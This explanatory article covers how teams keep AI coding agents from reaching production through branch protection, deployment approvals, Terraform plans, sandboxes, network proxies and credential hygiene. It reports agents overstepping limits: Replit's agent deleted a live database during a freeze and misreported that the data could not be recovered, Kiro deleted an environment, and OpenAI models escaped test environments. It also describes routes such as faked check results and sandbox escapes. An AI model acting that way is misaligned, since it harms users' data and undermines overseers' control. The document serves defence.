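Developers are much more reluctant to use AI for deployment than for writing code. The most quoted figure comes from the *Developer Survey 2025* by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, which reports that 76% don't plan to use AI for deployment and monitoring. This overstates the resistance, because the 76% is a share of only the 25,349 people who ruled out AI for at least one task.

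The survey gives a separate base for each possible answer, which makes it possible to work out the share of everyone who answered for this task:

| Answer for deployment and monitoring | People giving this answer for any task | Share choosing it for this task | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't plan to use AI | 25,349 | 75.8% | 19,200 |
| Plan to use it partially | 22,518 | 25.0% | 5,600 |
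| Plan to use it mostly | 12,790 | 15.1% | 1,900 |
| Already use it partially | 20,991 | 10.5% | 2,200 |
| Already use it mostly | 11,202 | 6.2% | 700 |

That makes about 29,700 people, of whom roughly 65% don't plan to use AI for deployment and monitoring and 10% already do. The calculation assumes that each person gave one answer per task, as the survey asked. The same method gives 24% who don't plan to use AI for writing code, so the gap remains after the correction. However, the question combines deployment with monitoring, and someone might let an AI read error reports but never let it release anything.

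Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) surveyed 1,100 developers and other professionals in late April 2026 and found that 59% used agents at work, up from 31% in the 2025 survey. Yet 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% block them from making unapproved changes to systems. The figures don't show whether respondents block these changes by removing the agent's credentials or only by reading each request before clicking "allow".

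Stack Overflow's full 2026 survey, published on 6 October, drew 30,903 valid responses. According to Libnanews' *Developers* (2026), almost half of respondents trust AI when they can easily verify its work, but only 6.6% trust it for important decisions. The respondents were volunteers, recruited partly through the company's site and mailing list, so they may differ from developers in general.

Executives seem more willing to let agents act on live systems. APMdigest's *75% of Companies Consider AI Essential to Operations* reports a PagerDuty survey in which 81% of executives said they trust AI agents to act on the company's behalf in a crisis such as an outage. PagerDuty sells software for handling outages, so it has an interest in that answer, and trusting an agent in an emergency is different from planning to use one for every release. But an executive who wants agents to fix outages will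 eventually need someone to give the agents production credentials, and the developers who would have to do it often have doubts.

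## Changes to production under human control

Suppose the imaginary bookshop has taken every production key away from its agent. The agent still writes much of the shop's code, so people and the pipeline have to deploy that code to the live servers, and someone must be able to block it before it gets there. GitHub has settings for both, but most are optional and several exempt administrators by default, so the shop's control over its code depends heavily on which ones it has turned on.

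### From the agent's branch to the live server

The agent works on its own branch. To keep it there, the team protects the main branch so that ordinary contributors can change it only through an approved pull request, as GitHub's *About protected branches* explains. Administrators are exempt unless the team also selects "Do not allow bypassing the above settings". If the shop's owner runs an agent under her administrator account with that option off, the agent can push straight to main.

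The pull request starts the tests, which run the agent's code, so the test job should have no production secrets. The team keeps those secrets in its production environment on GitHub, where only jobs that name the environment can get them.

The agent can edit workflow files and might write a test job that names the production environment. That job would have to wait for a reviewer. The team can also restrict which branches may deploy, so that a job on the agent's branch can't deploy at all. However, if the team chooses the "Protected branches only" option and the repository has no branch protection rules, GitHub lets every branch deploy.

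GitHub warns that jobs on a company's own machines don't run in an isolated container, even if they use environments. If the bookshop tests and deploys on the same computer, the agent's test code may be able to leave something there that affects the next deployment.

The team can also block the merge until the tests pass. But GitHub normally lets any person or program with write access set the result of a check. An agent with a developer's token could therefore report a pass for a test that failed. To prevent this, the team can accept the result only from a particular app. GitHub also treats a skipped check as satisfying the requirement.

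Next a colleague reviews the change and somebody merges it. The deployment job then pauses at the production environment until a reviewer approves or rejects it, as GitHub's *Reviewing deployments* describes. If the reviewer rejects the job, the workflow fails and the live shop stays as it was. Required reviewers may be expensive for a small business, because GitHub's Free, Pro and Team plans offer them only for public repositories.

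The job receives its short-lived credential only after the approval. The bookshop can configure its cloud provider to accept only signed statements from GitHub that name both its repository and the production environment, as GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference* explains. A test job's statement shows that the job came from a pull request, so the provider refuses it. If the shop sets a looser condition, such as accepting any repository it owns, the test job can also get the credential without anyone's approval.

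### Applying the plan that a person approved

Changes to servers need extra care because the same Terraform files can have different effects depending on which servers already exist. HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation* recommends that a person review the plan before the pipeline applies it.

Suppose a colleague at the bookshop reads and approves a plan on Monday that enlarges one disk. On Tuesday someone merges another change, which removes a database that looked unused. On Wednesday the pipeline runs "apply" without a saved plan, so Terraform makes a new plan from the current files, enlarges the disk and deletes the database. The colleague's approval of the larger disk also let the deletion through. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* warns that the final effect can differ from an earlier preview, and advises teams to check the final plan again.

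Applying a saved plan file prevents this. Terraform applies the saved plan without asking for confirmation, as HashiCorp notes, so a person has to approve it beforehand. HashiCorp also recommends having only one plan waiting at a time, because otherwise someone could approve one plan and the pipeline could apply another.

Terraform checks whether a saved plan is out of date before applying it. It keeps a record of the infrastructure it manages and gives each new version a higher serial number. A saved plan includes the number of the version it was based on, and Terraform rejects the plan if that number differs from the latest one, as a reply in the HashiCorp forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* explains. If the pipeline had already applied Tuesday's deletion, Monday's plan would fail and the colleague would have to read a new one.

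This safeguard covers only Terraform's own record. If an engineer changes a server by hand, the serial number stays the same, and Terraform may apply a plan based on outdated information. HashiCorp advises teams that use its hosted service to make sure nobody changes infrastructure outside the pipeline. Some runs on that service can't apply a saved plan, and for those HashiCorp also recommends prompt approval.

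Saved Terraform plans also need protection, because the file holds the full configuration and stores passwords in readable form, even if Terraform hides them on the screen. An agent that can read the file may have a production secret. HashiCorp warns that if a pipeline makes a plan for every pull request and passes secrets to Terraform at that point, anyone who can open a pull request can discover them. At the bookshop, that includes the agent. The shop could instead make the plan after the merge, with a read-only credential that only the pipeline holds, and show it to the reviewer.

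Some teams skip the review and let Terraform apply whatever it computes. HashiCorp recommends this only for infrastructure that isn't critical.

### Separation of duties

Separation of duties is the principle that no user should have enough privileges to misuse a system alone. In the payroll example from NIST's glossary entry *SoD*, the person who authorises a paycheck should not also be able to prepare it.

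An organisation can enforce the principle with fixed roles, such as a rule at the bookshop that developers never approve deployments. It can also check each action as it happens, so that a developer may approve her colleagues' releases but never her own. The second arrangement suits a shop with three engineers much better, since all of them write code.

Until October 2023, GitHub let required reviewers approve deployments they had started. GitHub's *Actions* (2023) announced a setting that prevents this, but teams have to turn it on.

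When a change needs a second person's approval, an agent and the person who directs it count as one party, even if the agent has its own account. If a developer asks an agent for a change and then approves the pull request it opens, the record shows two accounts but only one person took part. GitHub prevents this with its own cloud agent by barring whoever requested the work from approving it. If an automation starts the agent on a schedule, the person who created the automation can't approve the work. A team that gives another company's agent its own account will probably have to make such a rule itself, because GitHub may have no record of who asked for the work.

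A separate account is still useful, because the agent's actions are then logged separately from the engineer's. For this reason, Anthropic recommends one for agents that run in pipelines.

### What makes an approval a gate

Requiring a second person's approval reliably prevents unwanted changes to production only if the approval applies to an exact version, the approver has enough information to refuse, and the agent cannot change the approval requirement.

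Approval needs to apply to an exact version of the code. Otherwise, a developer can change the code after approval and merge something nobody reviewed. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*, guidance from a group that works on open-source security, adds that an attacker could insert dangerous code just before the merge. The risk grows with agents, since an agent still responding to review comments may push several more changes after a colleague has approved.

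GitHub can cancel an approval whenever the proposed changes differ from those the reviewer saw. A less strict setting keeps earlier approvals but requires someone other than the last person to push to approve the latest changes. This saves work on a large pull request with many reviewers. GitHub considers canceling old approvals safer if the team worries about someone adding unapproved content.

In Anthropic's playbook, the hook that guards production is a script that allows a release only if the approved change ticket names the exact version the agent is trying to ship, so approval of one version doesn't cover later changes to the code.

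A reviewer needs enough information to refuse a release. If he sees only "version 4f2c9e1 is waiting" for the bookshop's new column, he can do little except trust his colleagues. He needs to know which changes the release contains, whether the tests passed, how long the migration may lock a table of four million orders, and how the team would undo the release. He may still miss a fault, but without these details he has no grounds for refusing. He also needs to be able to refuse without breaking anything, and he can because a rejected job leaves the live shop unchanged.

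Neither engineers nor the agent should be able to change the rule that controls releases. If the team turns on Anthropic's release script in the project's own settings, any engineer can turn it off again. If the script is in the project folder, an engineer can edit it to allow every release, and so could an agent that can write to that folder. Anthropic therefore puts both the setting and the script where only an administrator can change them. The agent must also be unable to write to the ticket system, or it could approve its own ticket.

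The script runs inside the engineer's session, so an engineer can still make it approve a production release by altering that session. The script also recognises production by the deployment server's name, and whoever adds a server chooses its name. Anthropic's remedy is to have the production server check the ticket too. This check is much stronger because neither the engineer nor the agent controls that server.

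Some organisations set these rules for all their teams. The UK Health Security Agency's standard *Branch protection rules* requires teams to cancel outdated approvals and have the latest push approved. It also forbids them to let anyone bypass a required pull request.

### The prompt on the developer's screen

Many coding agents prompt their user for approval before running a command. Because the prompt has an "approve" button, people easily mistake it for a gate, which requires someone else's approval. Anthropic's release script treats the two differently. It shows a prompt when the person running the session can approve the release, but when someone else must approve, it blocks the release until that person's approval is on record.

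| | Permission prompt | Protected deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The developer who started the agent | A colleague |
| What the decision covers | Usually one command | A whole release |
| How often | Dozens or hundreds of times a day | Once per release |
| Who can turn it off | Often the developer | An administrator |

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for the way people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve.

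The high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are routine and should be approved. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they object more often when they see a whole proposal. However, they may be rejecting plans they dislike rather than plans they consider dangerous.

Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

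The testers rejected so few of the dangerous commands that engineers who rejected three times as many would still approve more than half. This limits the force of two objections to the result. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so an engineer with her own company's database open would probably be more careful. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check.

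Many users have stopped seeing some or all of the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. Sixty-two percent of all users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for terminal commands.

Anthropic's replacement, called auto mode, has a separate model judge the riskier actions. In the study it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The judging model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. Anthropic found that it did less well on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, missing 17% of them. In most of the missed cases, it identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the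 branch's history.

Auto mode may well be safer than a tired user, though almost all the evidence for this comes from Anthropic, which sells it. Auto mode doesn't add a second person, and Anthropic doesn't claim that it replaces one. For high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, Anthropic recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves.

### The AWS Cost Explorer outage

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their cloud spending, stopped working in one region in mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused the outage. Amazon disputed the report.

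The newspaper's sources were four people familiar with the matter, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. They said engineers had let Kiro make certain changes and that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated the tool as an extension of the engineer who ran it and gave it the same permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which such changes normally require. A senior employee said a second outage involved another Amazon coding tool and called both outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

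Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It said the interruption was brief, affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. It called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer had used a role with "broader permissions than expected".

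Apart from the disagreement about a second outage, the two versions are easier to reconcile than their tone suggests. Both describe an engineer whose account had more access to production than it should have. The newspaper's sources emphasise what the agent did with that access and the fact that no approval was required, while Amazon emphasises the access itself. All of these could have contributed. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted a production environment.

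Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it takes any action. But that request goes to the engineer running the tool, who may have approved the deletion or turned the requests off. The published accounts don't establish which, but in either case no second person had to agree. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands in production, and that nobody should have so much access without peer review.

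After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access. The Stack noted that the company didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent. The rule's effect also depends on what the peer approves. If a colleague approves an engineer's access for the afternoon, an agent in that engineer's session can still delete whatever the engineer's role allows. A colleague who has to approve each change would see the deletion beforehand and could refuse it.

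### Emergencies and rollbacks

An approval requirement won't last long if nobody can approve changes at night. If the bookshop's checkout breaks at three in the morning and the only reviewer is asleep, somebody will find a way to bypass the review and may leave that workaround in place afterwards.

The simplest answer is to make the normal approval process work at night. GitHub requires only one approval, so the shop can list everyone on its emergency rota as a reviewer. The engineer who gets the alarm prepares the fix, and a second person on the rota reads and approves it. This may take ten minutes longer than acting alone, but the delay is usually worthwhile when a tired person is making a change in a hurry.

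Sometimes nobody else is available to approve an urgent repair. GitHub's administrator bypass, which is on by default, works as emergency access, but administrators can also use it when there is no emergency. The team can turn it off and create a separate emergency account that nobody uses for daily work. Signing in to that account should alert the rest of the team, and the engineer should do so on a machine where no agent is running. After the repair, the team changes the password, removes any settings that point to the live database and has a colleague review what the engineer did.

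Rolling back to the previous version is often the quickest repair. The team has already approved that version, so Anthropic's advance approval of rollbacks is reasonable if someone has checked what happens to newer customer data. In Anthropic's staging example, the agent releases a version, waits for a report covering five minutes, and rolls back if more than 1% of requests to any part of the site fail with a server error. Setting the threshold beforehand avoids arguments about it during an outage.

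Servers are harder to roll back than code. If the bookshop restores yesterday's Terraform files, Terraform makes a new plan to match them, and that plan removes whatever the team has added since. It would delete a storage disk added this morning, along with any courier notes customers have saved on it. A general approval of rollbacks shouldn't cover this plan, and someone needs to read it before Terraform applies it.

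Engineers also have to add manual repairs to the Terraform files. Suppose the engineer doubles the database server's memory in the cloud provider's control panel during an outage. HashiCorp explains that Terraform's "refresh-only" mode can update its record after such a change. But if nobody edits the files as well, the next ordinary plan will include reducing the memory to its original size, and a colleague who doesn't know about the repair may approve it.

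## Instructions, sandboxes and network limits

Colleagues review an agent's change only after the agent has finished it, so something else has to keep the agent away from production while it works. A team can tell the agent what to leave alone, have the harness check each action before carrying it out, or have the operating system or the network block the action.

Suppose the bookshop keeps the live database's password in a file that its agent should never open. An instruction to leave the file alone works if the model follows it, and a rule in the harness works if the harness recognises every command that would open the file. If the operating system denies the agent access, the file stays closed even when both of these fail.

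### A code freeze that existed only in words

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out Replit, a platform that uses an AI agent to build apps and then hosts them. He had told the agent that a freeze was in force and it must not change anything. The agent deleted the app's live database anyway. The database held 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr, and the agent had ignored eleven warnings in capital letters.

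Most of the detail comes from Lemkin, but Fortune reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called this unacceptable. The agent's later messages attributed the deletion to panic after its queries came back empty. They are weak evidence about the cause, because they also included the claim that nobody could recover the data, and Lemkin then recovered it.

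The app used one database for both development and live data, which Lemkin's team had never suspected. The agent therefore had a working connection to the live records throughout the freeze, and the eleven warnings it received could not remove that connection.

Models probably follow instructions better now than they did in 2025, and instructions are still worth writing because they reduce how often an agent tries something it shouldn't. But an agent may run thousands of commands in a week, and ignoring an instruction once can be enough to lose a database.

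Within days Masad announced separate databases for development and production, better rollback, and a planning mode that lets users talk to the agent without it changing anything. The separate databases began as a beta, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. Lemkin welcomed most of this but doubted that planning mode would enforce a freeze. His doubt seems fair, because the mode restrains the agent only while the user stays in it.

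Today the agent cannot modify the production database that Replit manages. For most apps it can still read live data through a read-only copy that Replit keeps up to date. If the agent drops a column from the development database, the change reaches the production database when the user next publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user try the app on a migrated copy of production, and applies the changes only after the user approves.

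This is a large improvement, because preventing direct changes to the live data no longer depends on the agent following instructions. It still falls short of full isolation, because the agent reads production data and the person who approves a database change is often the person who asked the agent for it. If the agent has renamed a column and the approver doesn't confirm the rename when prompted by Replit, publishing deletes the data in that column. Such tools appeal most to people who don't program, and they may not understand the prompt well enough to answer it correctly.

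Replit took longer to fix a related fault. Copying an app used to copy its database connection too, so the two apps and their published versions used the same database. Replit shut down these shared databases in June 2026, more than ten months after Lemkin lost his database.

### Rules that the harness checks

Before Claude Code uses a tool, it checks the request against permission rules that allow the request, block it or require Claude Code to ask the user. The University of Vermont tells its users that Claude Code checks these rules itself, while the operating system enforces the sandbox's limits. Claude Code applies the rules to the text of a command before the command runs. The sandbox restricts the running program, so its limits hold "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests", as Anthropic puts it.

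At the bookshop, a rule might forbid the agent to open the live settings file but let it run the tests. If a test loads that file and prints an error, the agent may get the password without asking to open the file. UIS DevOps tells its developers not to rely on a tool's own file permissions to protect secrets, partly because an agent that can run commands may still read the file through a terminal.

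Claude Code's sandbox has the opposite gap. It restricts shell commands but not Claude Code's built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages, so the Read tool may still open a file that the sandbox hides from shell commands. The simplest fix is to write the limit as a permission rule and turn the sandbox on, because Claude Code then adds the rule to the sandbox's limits. Connectors and hooks also run outside the sandbox. Anthropic explains that a team has to run all of Claude Code inside a container or similar enclosure to put everything behind one boundary.

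Users cannot override an administrator's deny rule, but according to the University of Vermont, they can widen what the sandbox lets commands read, because Claude Code merges their settings with the administrator's. A separate setting prevents this by making Claude Code accept only the administrator's list of readable paths.

### What a sandbox shares with the host

Every program must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files and network connections. An operating-system sandbox sets limits on a command, and the kernel enforces them on that command and every program it starts. Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, both use Seatbelt on a Mac and bubblewrap on Linux for this, according to Anthropic's documentation and OpenAI's *Sandbox*. The command still runs on the developer's own kernel, among her own files, so anything the limits let it reach is the original,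 not a copy.

A container gives programs their own view of files, processes and the network, but they still use the host's kernel. The developer's home folder isn't in the container unless someone puts it there. The team starts with nothing and adds what the agent needs, so mistakes are easier to spot than with an operating-system sandbox, where the team starts with the whole machine and has to think of everything to remove.

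A flaw in the kernel could let a program out of either arrangement. gVisor, an extra layer for containers, reduces this risk by handling most of a program's requests itself, so fewer reach the host's kernel. A virtual machine goes further by running its own kernel on simulated hardware, sharing only the physical machine and the simulation software. Anthropic cautions that virtual machines aren't automatically safer than gVisor, because their security depends on the quality of that software. Virtual machines can be fast, and one system, Firecracker, can start one in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory.

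Whether an agent can reach production usually depends more on what the team puts inside the sandbox than on how strongly the sandbox is isolated. If the bookshop's developer shares her home folder with a virtual machine, an agent running there can read her cloud keys. A plain container with only the shop's code and some fake passwords would protect production better. Anthropic also warns against giving a sandbox access to the connection that controls Docker, a common program for running containers, because this effectively gives the agent access to the host as well.

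The project folder is shared too, so an agent could escape by writing a file there that a trusted program later runs, as VirtusLab warned. Git can run small scripts called hooks whenever a developer saves a change. If the agent could write a hook, the developer's Git would run it with her full access. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor (a code editor with a built-in agent) all block writes to Git's hooks and to their own main settings files. Claude Code also protects the folders for skills and custom agents, which later sessions load, while Cursor leaves its equivalents writable.

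### Allowlists and proxies

A network allowlist names the addresses a program may contact and blocks the rest. Agents usually enforce it through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that all of the agent's traffic must pass through. In Claude Code on Linux, a sandboxed command has no network connection of its own. To reach a package registry, for example, it sends a request to the proxy, which checks the registry's name against the list. The proxy then looks up the name's IP address and blocks the request if the name leads only to the developer's own machine or to the address where a cloud server can fetch information about itself, sometimes including credentials.

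Live databases often sit on a company's internal network, so a proxy's treatment of private addresses matters. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex's proxy by default blocks hostnames that resolve to private addresses, even if they are on the allowlist. Cursor's *sandbox.json reference* also lists private addresses as blocked by default. Claude Code connects to an internal hostname once somebody has allowed it, so one careless allowlist entry could open a route to a live database.

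Most database programs ignore the proxy, so Claude Code's sandbox stops them from connecting even to an allowed address. This helps protect the live database but also keeps the agent from reaching a practice one. Anthropic's solution is an exception that runs a chosen script outside the sandbox with the developer's full access. The agent may be able to edit that script, so Anthropic advises developers to require a prompt before each run and review the script when the prompt appears.

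An agent can send data to an allowed destination as well as fetch data from it. Most traffic is encrypted, so an ordinary proxy can read where it is going but not what it contains. If the bookshop allows GitHub so that the agent can fetch a library, the proxy can't detect the agent uploading a customer list there. Anthropic warns about broad allowlist entries such as github.com for this reason, and adds that a program may be able to disguise a forbidden destination as an allowed one. A proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic gives more protection, but the team has to manage extra certificates. In Docker's agent sandboxes, a rule can match the method and path of a web request, so a team can allow one part of a service and block the rest.

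An allowed service may also connect to other systems. Suppose the agent may contact the bookshop's internal reporting tool, which runs queries on the live database. The proxy lets the agent's request through because the tool is a permitted destination, and the tool then queries the database. Someone has to check what each allowed service can reach, whether or not the proxy also adds keys to the agent's requests.

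Name lookups need limits too, because a lookup is a message that leaves the sandbox. According to Docker's *Default security posture*, the sandbox sends lookups to an internal service that enforces the same network policy as other traffic. Codex checks the address a name leads to before allowing the connection, but OpenAI says someone who controls the lookup service might still get around this check. For teams that face such an attacker, OpenAI recommends an additional limit at a lower level of the network.

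OpenAI says it also limits Codex's network access in its own work. Its policy allows expected destinations, blocks ones the company doesn't want Codex to reach and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. The bookshop could do the same, but approvals help only if the person giving them knows why the agent is trying to reach the address.

### Defaults in three coding agents

Coding agents differ in how much they restrict by default. The table shows the defaults their makers documented in autumn 2026. Every row after the first assumes the sandbox is running.

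| | Claude Code | Codex on a developer's machine | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off until someone turns it on | On | Depends on the run mode |
| What commands can read | Nearly the whole computer, including credential files | Files, except those a profile hides | The whole file system, including the folder for SSH keys |
| What commands can change | The project folder and a temporary folder | The project folder and temporary folders | The project folder and temporary folders |
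| Network | No addresses until someone allows them | Off | Blocked |

All three limit changes and connections much more than they limit reading, so they protect secrets less than they seem to. Even with the network off, the harness sends the output of each command to the model, so if a command prints a key, the model's provider receives it.

Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to hide, so it keeps commands from reading credential files and environment variables only if someone has named them. Cursor offers a stricter setting that asks before the agent reads outside the project, and hides the private keys in the SSH folder from sandboxed commands. Codex can also make chosen files unreadable. These settings are worth using, but a team that keeps its live keys off the machine doesn't need to remember every file that might contain one.

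Codex has one setting that gives commands network access and another that turns on the proxy that enforces the allowlist. Turning on only the first lets commands connect anywhere, while turning on only the second has no effect because the network is still off. A developer who turns on only the first so that the agent can install a library may wrongly believe that her allowlist is limiting it.

The cloud version of Codex avoids part of this problem by splitting each task into two phases. A setup phase with internet access installs the libraries, and the agent then works offline by default. Before the agent starts, OpenAI also removes any secrets configured for the environment, including credentials used to fetch the libraries.

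### When the sandbox isn't there

UIS DevOps warns that a sandbox can be off, can fall back to running commands without one, or can leave files and environment variables readable. It tells developers to check what their sandbox blocks before trusting it with secrets. Claude Code has all three problems by default. It runs commands unsandboxed if a Linux machine lacks a required package, and does the same on Windows unless the developer works in WSL2, a Linux environment inside Windows. An administrator can make it refuse to start instead. Codex displays a warning at startup when the Linux component its sandbox needs is missing.

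Commands can also run outside a working sandbox. When a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, the agent may ask to rerun it outside. In the ordinary mode the developer sees a prompt, but the testers in Anthropic's study refused fewer than one in seven dangerous commands at such prompts. No prompt appears if the developer has already allowed that kind of command, so a rule that lets the agent use a download tool freely also lets it use the tool outside the sandbox. Turning off these retries prevents this, but some commands will then fail and the developer will have to run them herself.

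Settings can also come with someone else's code. Cursor combines the project's settings file with the user's own and allows the addresses listed in either. The agent cannot write to the project's file, but a developer who downloads a stranger's project may get its allowlist too. An administrator's allowlist replaces both, which is a good reason for a company to set one.

Sandboxes are still worth using. Without one, an agent can use every file, session and network connection that its developer can, and asking her to approve each command instead works poorly. A sandbox also lets the agent do routine work without interrupting her, so she can give more attention to the few requests that go beyond the sandbox.

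### What OpenAI changed about internet access

The OpenAI models that reached Hugging Face's live systems in July 2026 were running in a test environment that OpenAI believed was closed. After the incident, OpenAI reduced the connections between its research environments and the internet, but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication services. It later had its own agents look for weaknesses. They found vulnerabilities that gave limited internet access in almost all of these services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

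By then OpenAI had built what it calls an "offline world", a stored copy of the web where its models can learn to search and use applications. On 20 September OpenAI paused its frontier training after a model got outside this copy through a misconfigured name lookup service. Training resumed on 1 October, according to a company statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026).

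OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and considers that access unnecessary for "most evaluation" too, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. It plans to continue this until better safeguards justify more access, but does not say what those safeguards would be. It has also reserved computing power to attack its own environments continuously, and uses the results to decide whether training and testing can go ahead.

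OpenAI's agents also found ways out of virtual machines, which shows that even the strongest common form of isolation needs maintenance. OpenAI says the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. This leaves open whether they found routes that were harder to exploit or that the monitors would have detected, and it is OpenAI's own account of its security.

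The bookshop's situation is much less extreme, because nobody there is testing how well a model can break into systems. But the finding about leftover services still applies to ordinary companies. The shop's allowlist probably includes an error tracker or a logging service that nobody thinks of as a way out. Removing an entry is more reliable than guarding it. The team can often remove entries by installing libraries before the agent starts, as Codex's cloud version does.

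### Testing the sandbox from inside

A team can find most of these faults by having the agent try things that should fail, using harmless targets. For example, somebody at the bookshop can put made-up passwords in a file and an environment variable, hide them with the same settings that protect the real ones, and see whether the agent can read them. If the agent read a real key during a test, the shop would have to replace that key.

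| What the agent tries | Expected result | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Write a file in the project folder | Works | The limits are too tight, or the test is faulty |
| Write a file in the home folder | Fails | The sandbox is off or did not start |
| Read the fake password file from a terminal, then with the built-in file tool | Both fail | The limit covers only one route |
| Print the fake environment variable | Shows nothing | Commands inherit the developer's variables |
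| Contact the package registry | Works | The allowlist or proxy is faulty |
| Contact a website that isn't on the list | Fails | The network limit is off |
| Contact the live server by name and by numerical address | Both fail | The network limit leaves a route to production |

The tests that should succeed matter because a connection can fail for reasons unrelated to the sandbox. If the live server is down, the agent's connection will fail even if the team has configured the sandbox badly. Someone should confirm from an authorised machine that the server is running and reachable during the agent's test.

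In Claude Code, the agent has to run the test commands itself, because a command that the developer types at the harness's prompt usually runs outside the sandbox. If the agent offers to retry a blocked command outside the sandbox, the developer should decline. Codex has a command that runs any program under its sandbox, with an option on a Mac to record what the sandbox blocked. With either tool, someone should read the output itself, since an agent's summary can be wrong, as Lemkin found when he asked about his database.

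Teams should repeat the tests on every operating system they use, because a pass on a Mac doesn't show whether the same limits hold on Windows. In a forum report, *Command Allowlist is silently ignored when "Auto-Run in Sandbox" is enabled*, a Cursor user found that the editor's list of approved commands had no effect in sandbox mode, and Cursor replied that this was a known issue. The user's Windows log also listed the blocking of direct network connections as "best-effort".

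They should also repeat the tests after each update, because updates can change what a setting does. Until version 2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy connected an allowed hostname to whatever address it resolved to, including services on the developer's own machine. Until version 2.1.285, a project's settings could override a user's decision to forbid retries outside the sandbox. Both updates made the sandbox stricter, but a developer who had read only the setting's name would have believed she was already protected. Old settings can also remain in place after an update. Docker keeps the network preset from an earlier installation without prompting the user again, so a laptop once set to allow all connections will continue to allow them.

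## Credentials that reach production

A sandbox limits what an agent can do on the developer's computer, but production servers run elsewhere and accept any request with a valid credential. An agent inside a good sandbox can therefore still misuse a remote service through a legitimate login, as *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) warns.

Agents usually get these logins without anyone deciding to share them. A program that a developer starts can read whatever she can read, including the files and environment variables that hold most of her keys. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) concludes that a coding agent on a personal laptop has the same access permissions as its user, so it could find her logins and use them.

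Developers have run their programs this way for decades. A text editor has the same access, but it doesn't search for a key to finish a job, as an agent might. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) gives further reasons why agents make the habit more dangerous. They read text that strangers wrote, start programs that their own safeguards don't observe, and act quickly with nobody checking each step.

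Most of these keys are bearer secrets, which work for whoever holds them, from any machine. The service that receives one can't distinguish an action the developer wanted from one her agent took because of instructions on a malicious web page. Security engineers call an agent in this position a "confused deputy", because it uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

### Where the keys are

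The most familiar place to find credentials is an environment file, usually named .env, where a project keeps the passwords it needs while running. Credentials are also stored in environment variables. Many developers set these in a profile that loads whenever they open a terminal, so a key added for one afternoon's work may still reach every agent a year later. UIS DevOps bans production secrets from all of these places, from the editor's own variables, and from any container the agent can inspect.

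Cloud logins are easier to overlook. Suppose the imaginary bookshop's developer signs in to the live project with gcloud, Google's command-line tool, then switches to the test project before starting her agent. The switch changes only the default project for her commands. Her login stays cached, and the agent can switch back. The same problem arises with kubectl, a tool for managing clusters of servers that run containers. UIS DevOps tells its staff to revoke the login and remove the production entries before running an agent. Revoking the gcloud login takes two commands, because the tool stores one login for itself and another for the programs a developer writes.

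A password manager protects keys well while it is locked, but once the developer unlocks it, an agent may be able to use its command-line tool or open window. The Cambridge team is replacing the secret values in its repositories with references that name where each secret is stored in the password manager, though some repositories still contain the values. An agent is allowed to read a reference but not to look up the value. The running application still needs the real password, so an agent that can inspect the application's container can read the password there.

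Browsers also hold logins, so an agent that controls a developer's everyday browser can open the cloud provider's control panel under the developer's account without finding a key. UIS DevOps requires a separate browser profile for agents, signed in only to what the task needs and never to the password manager.

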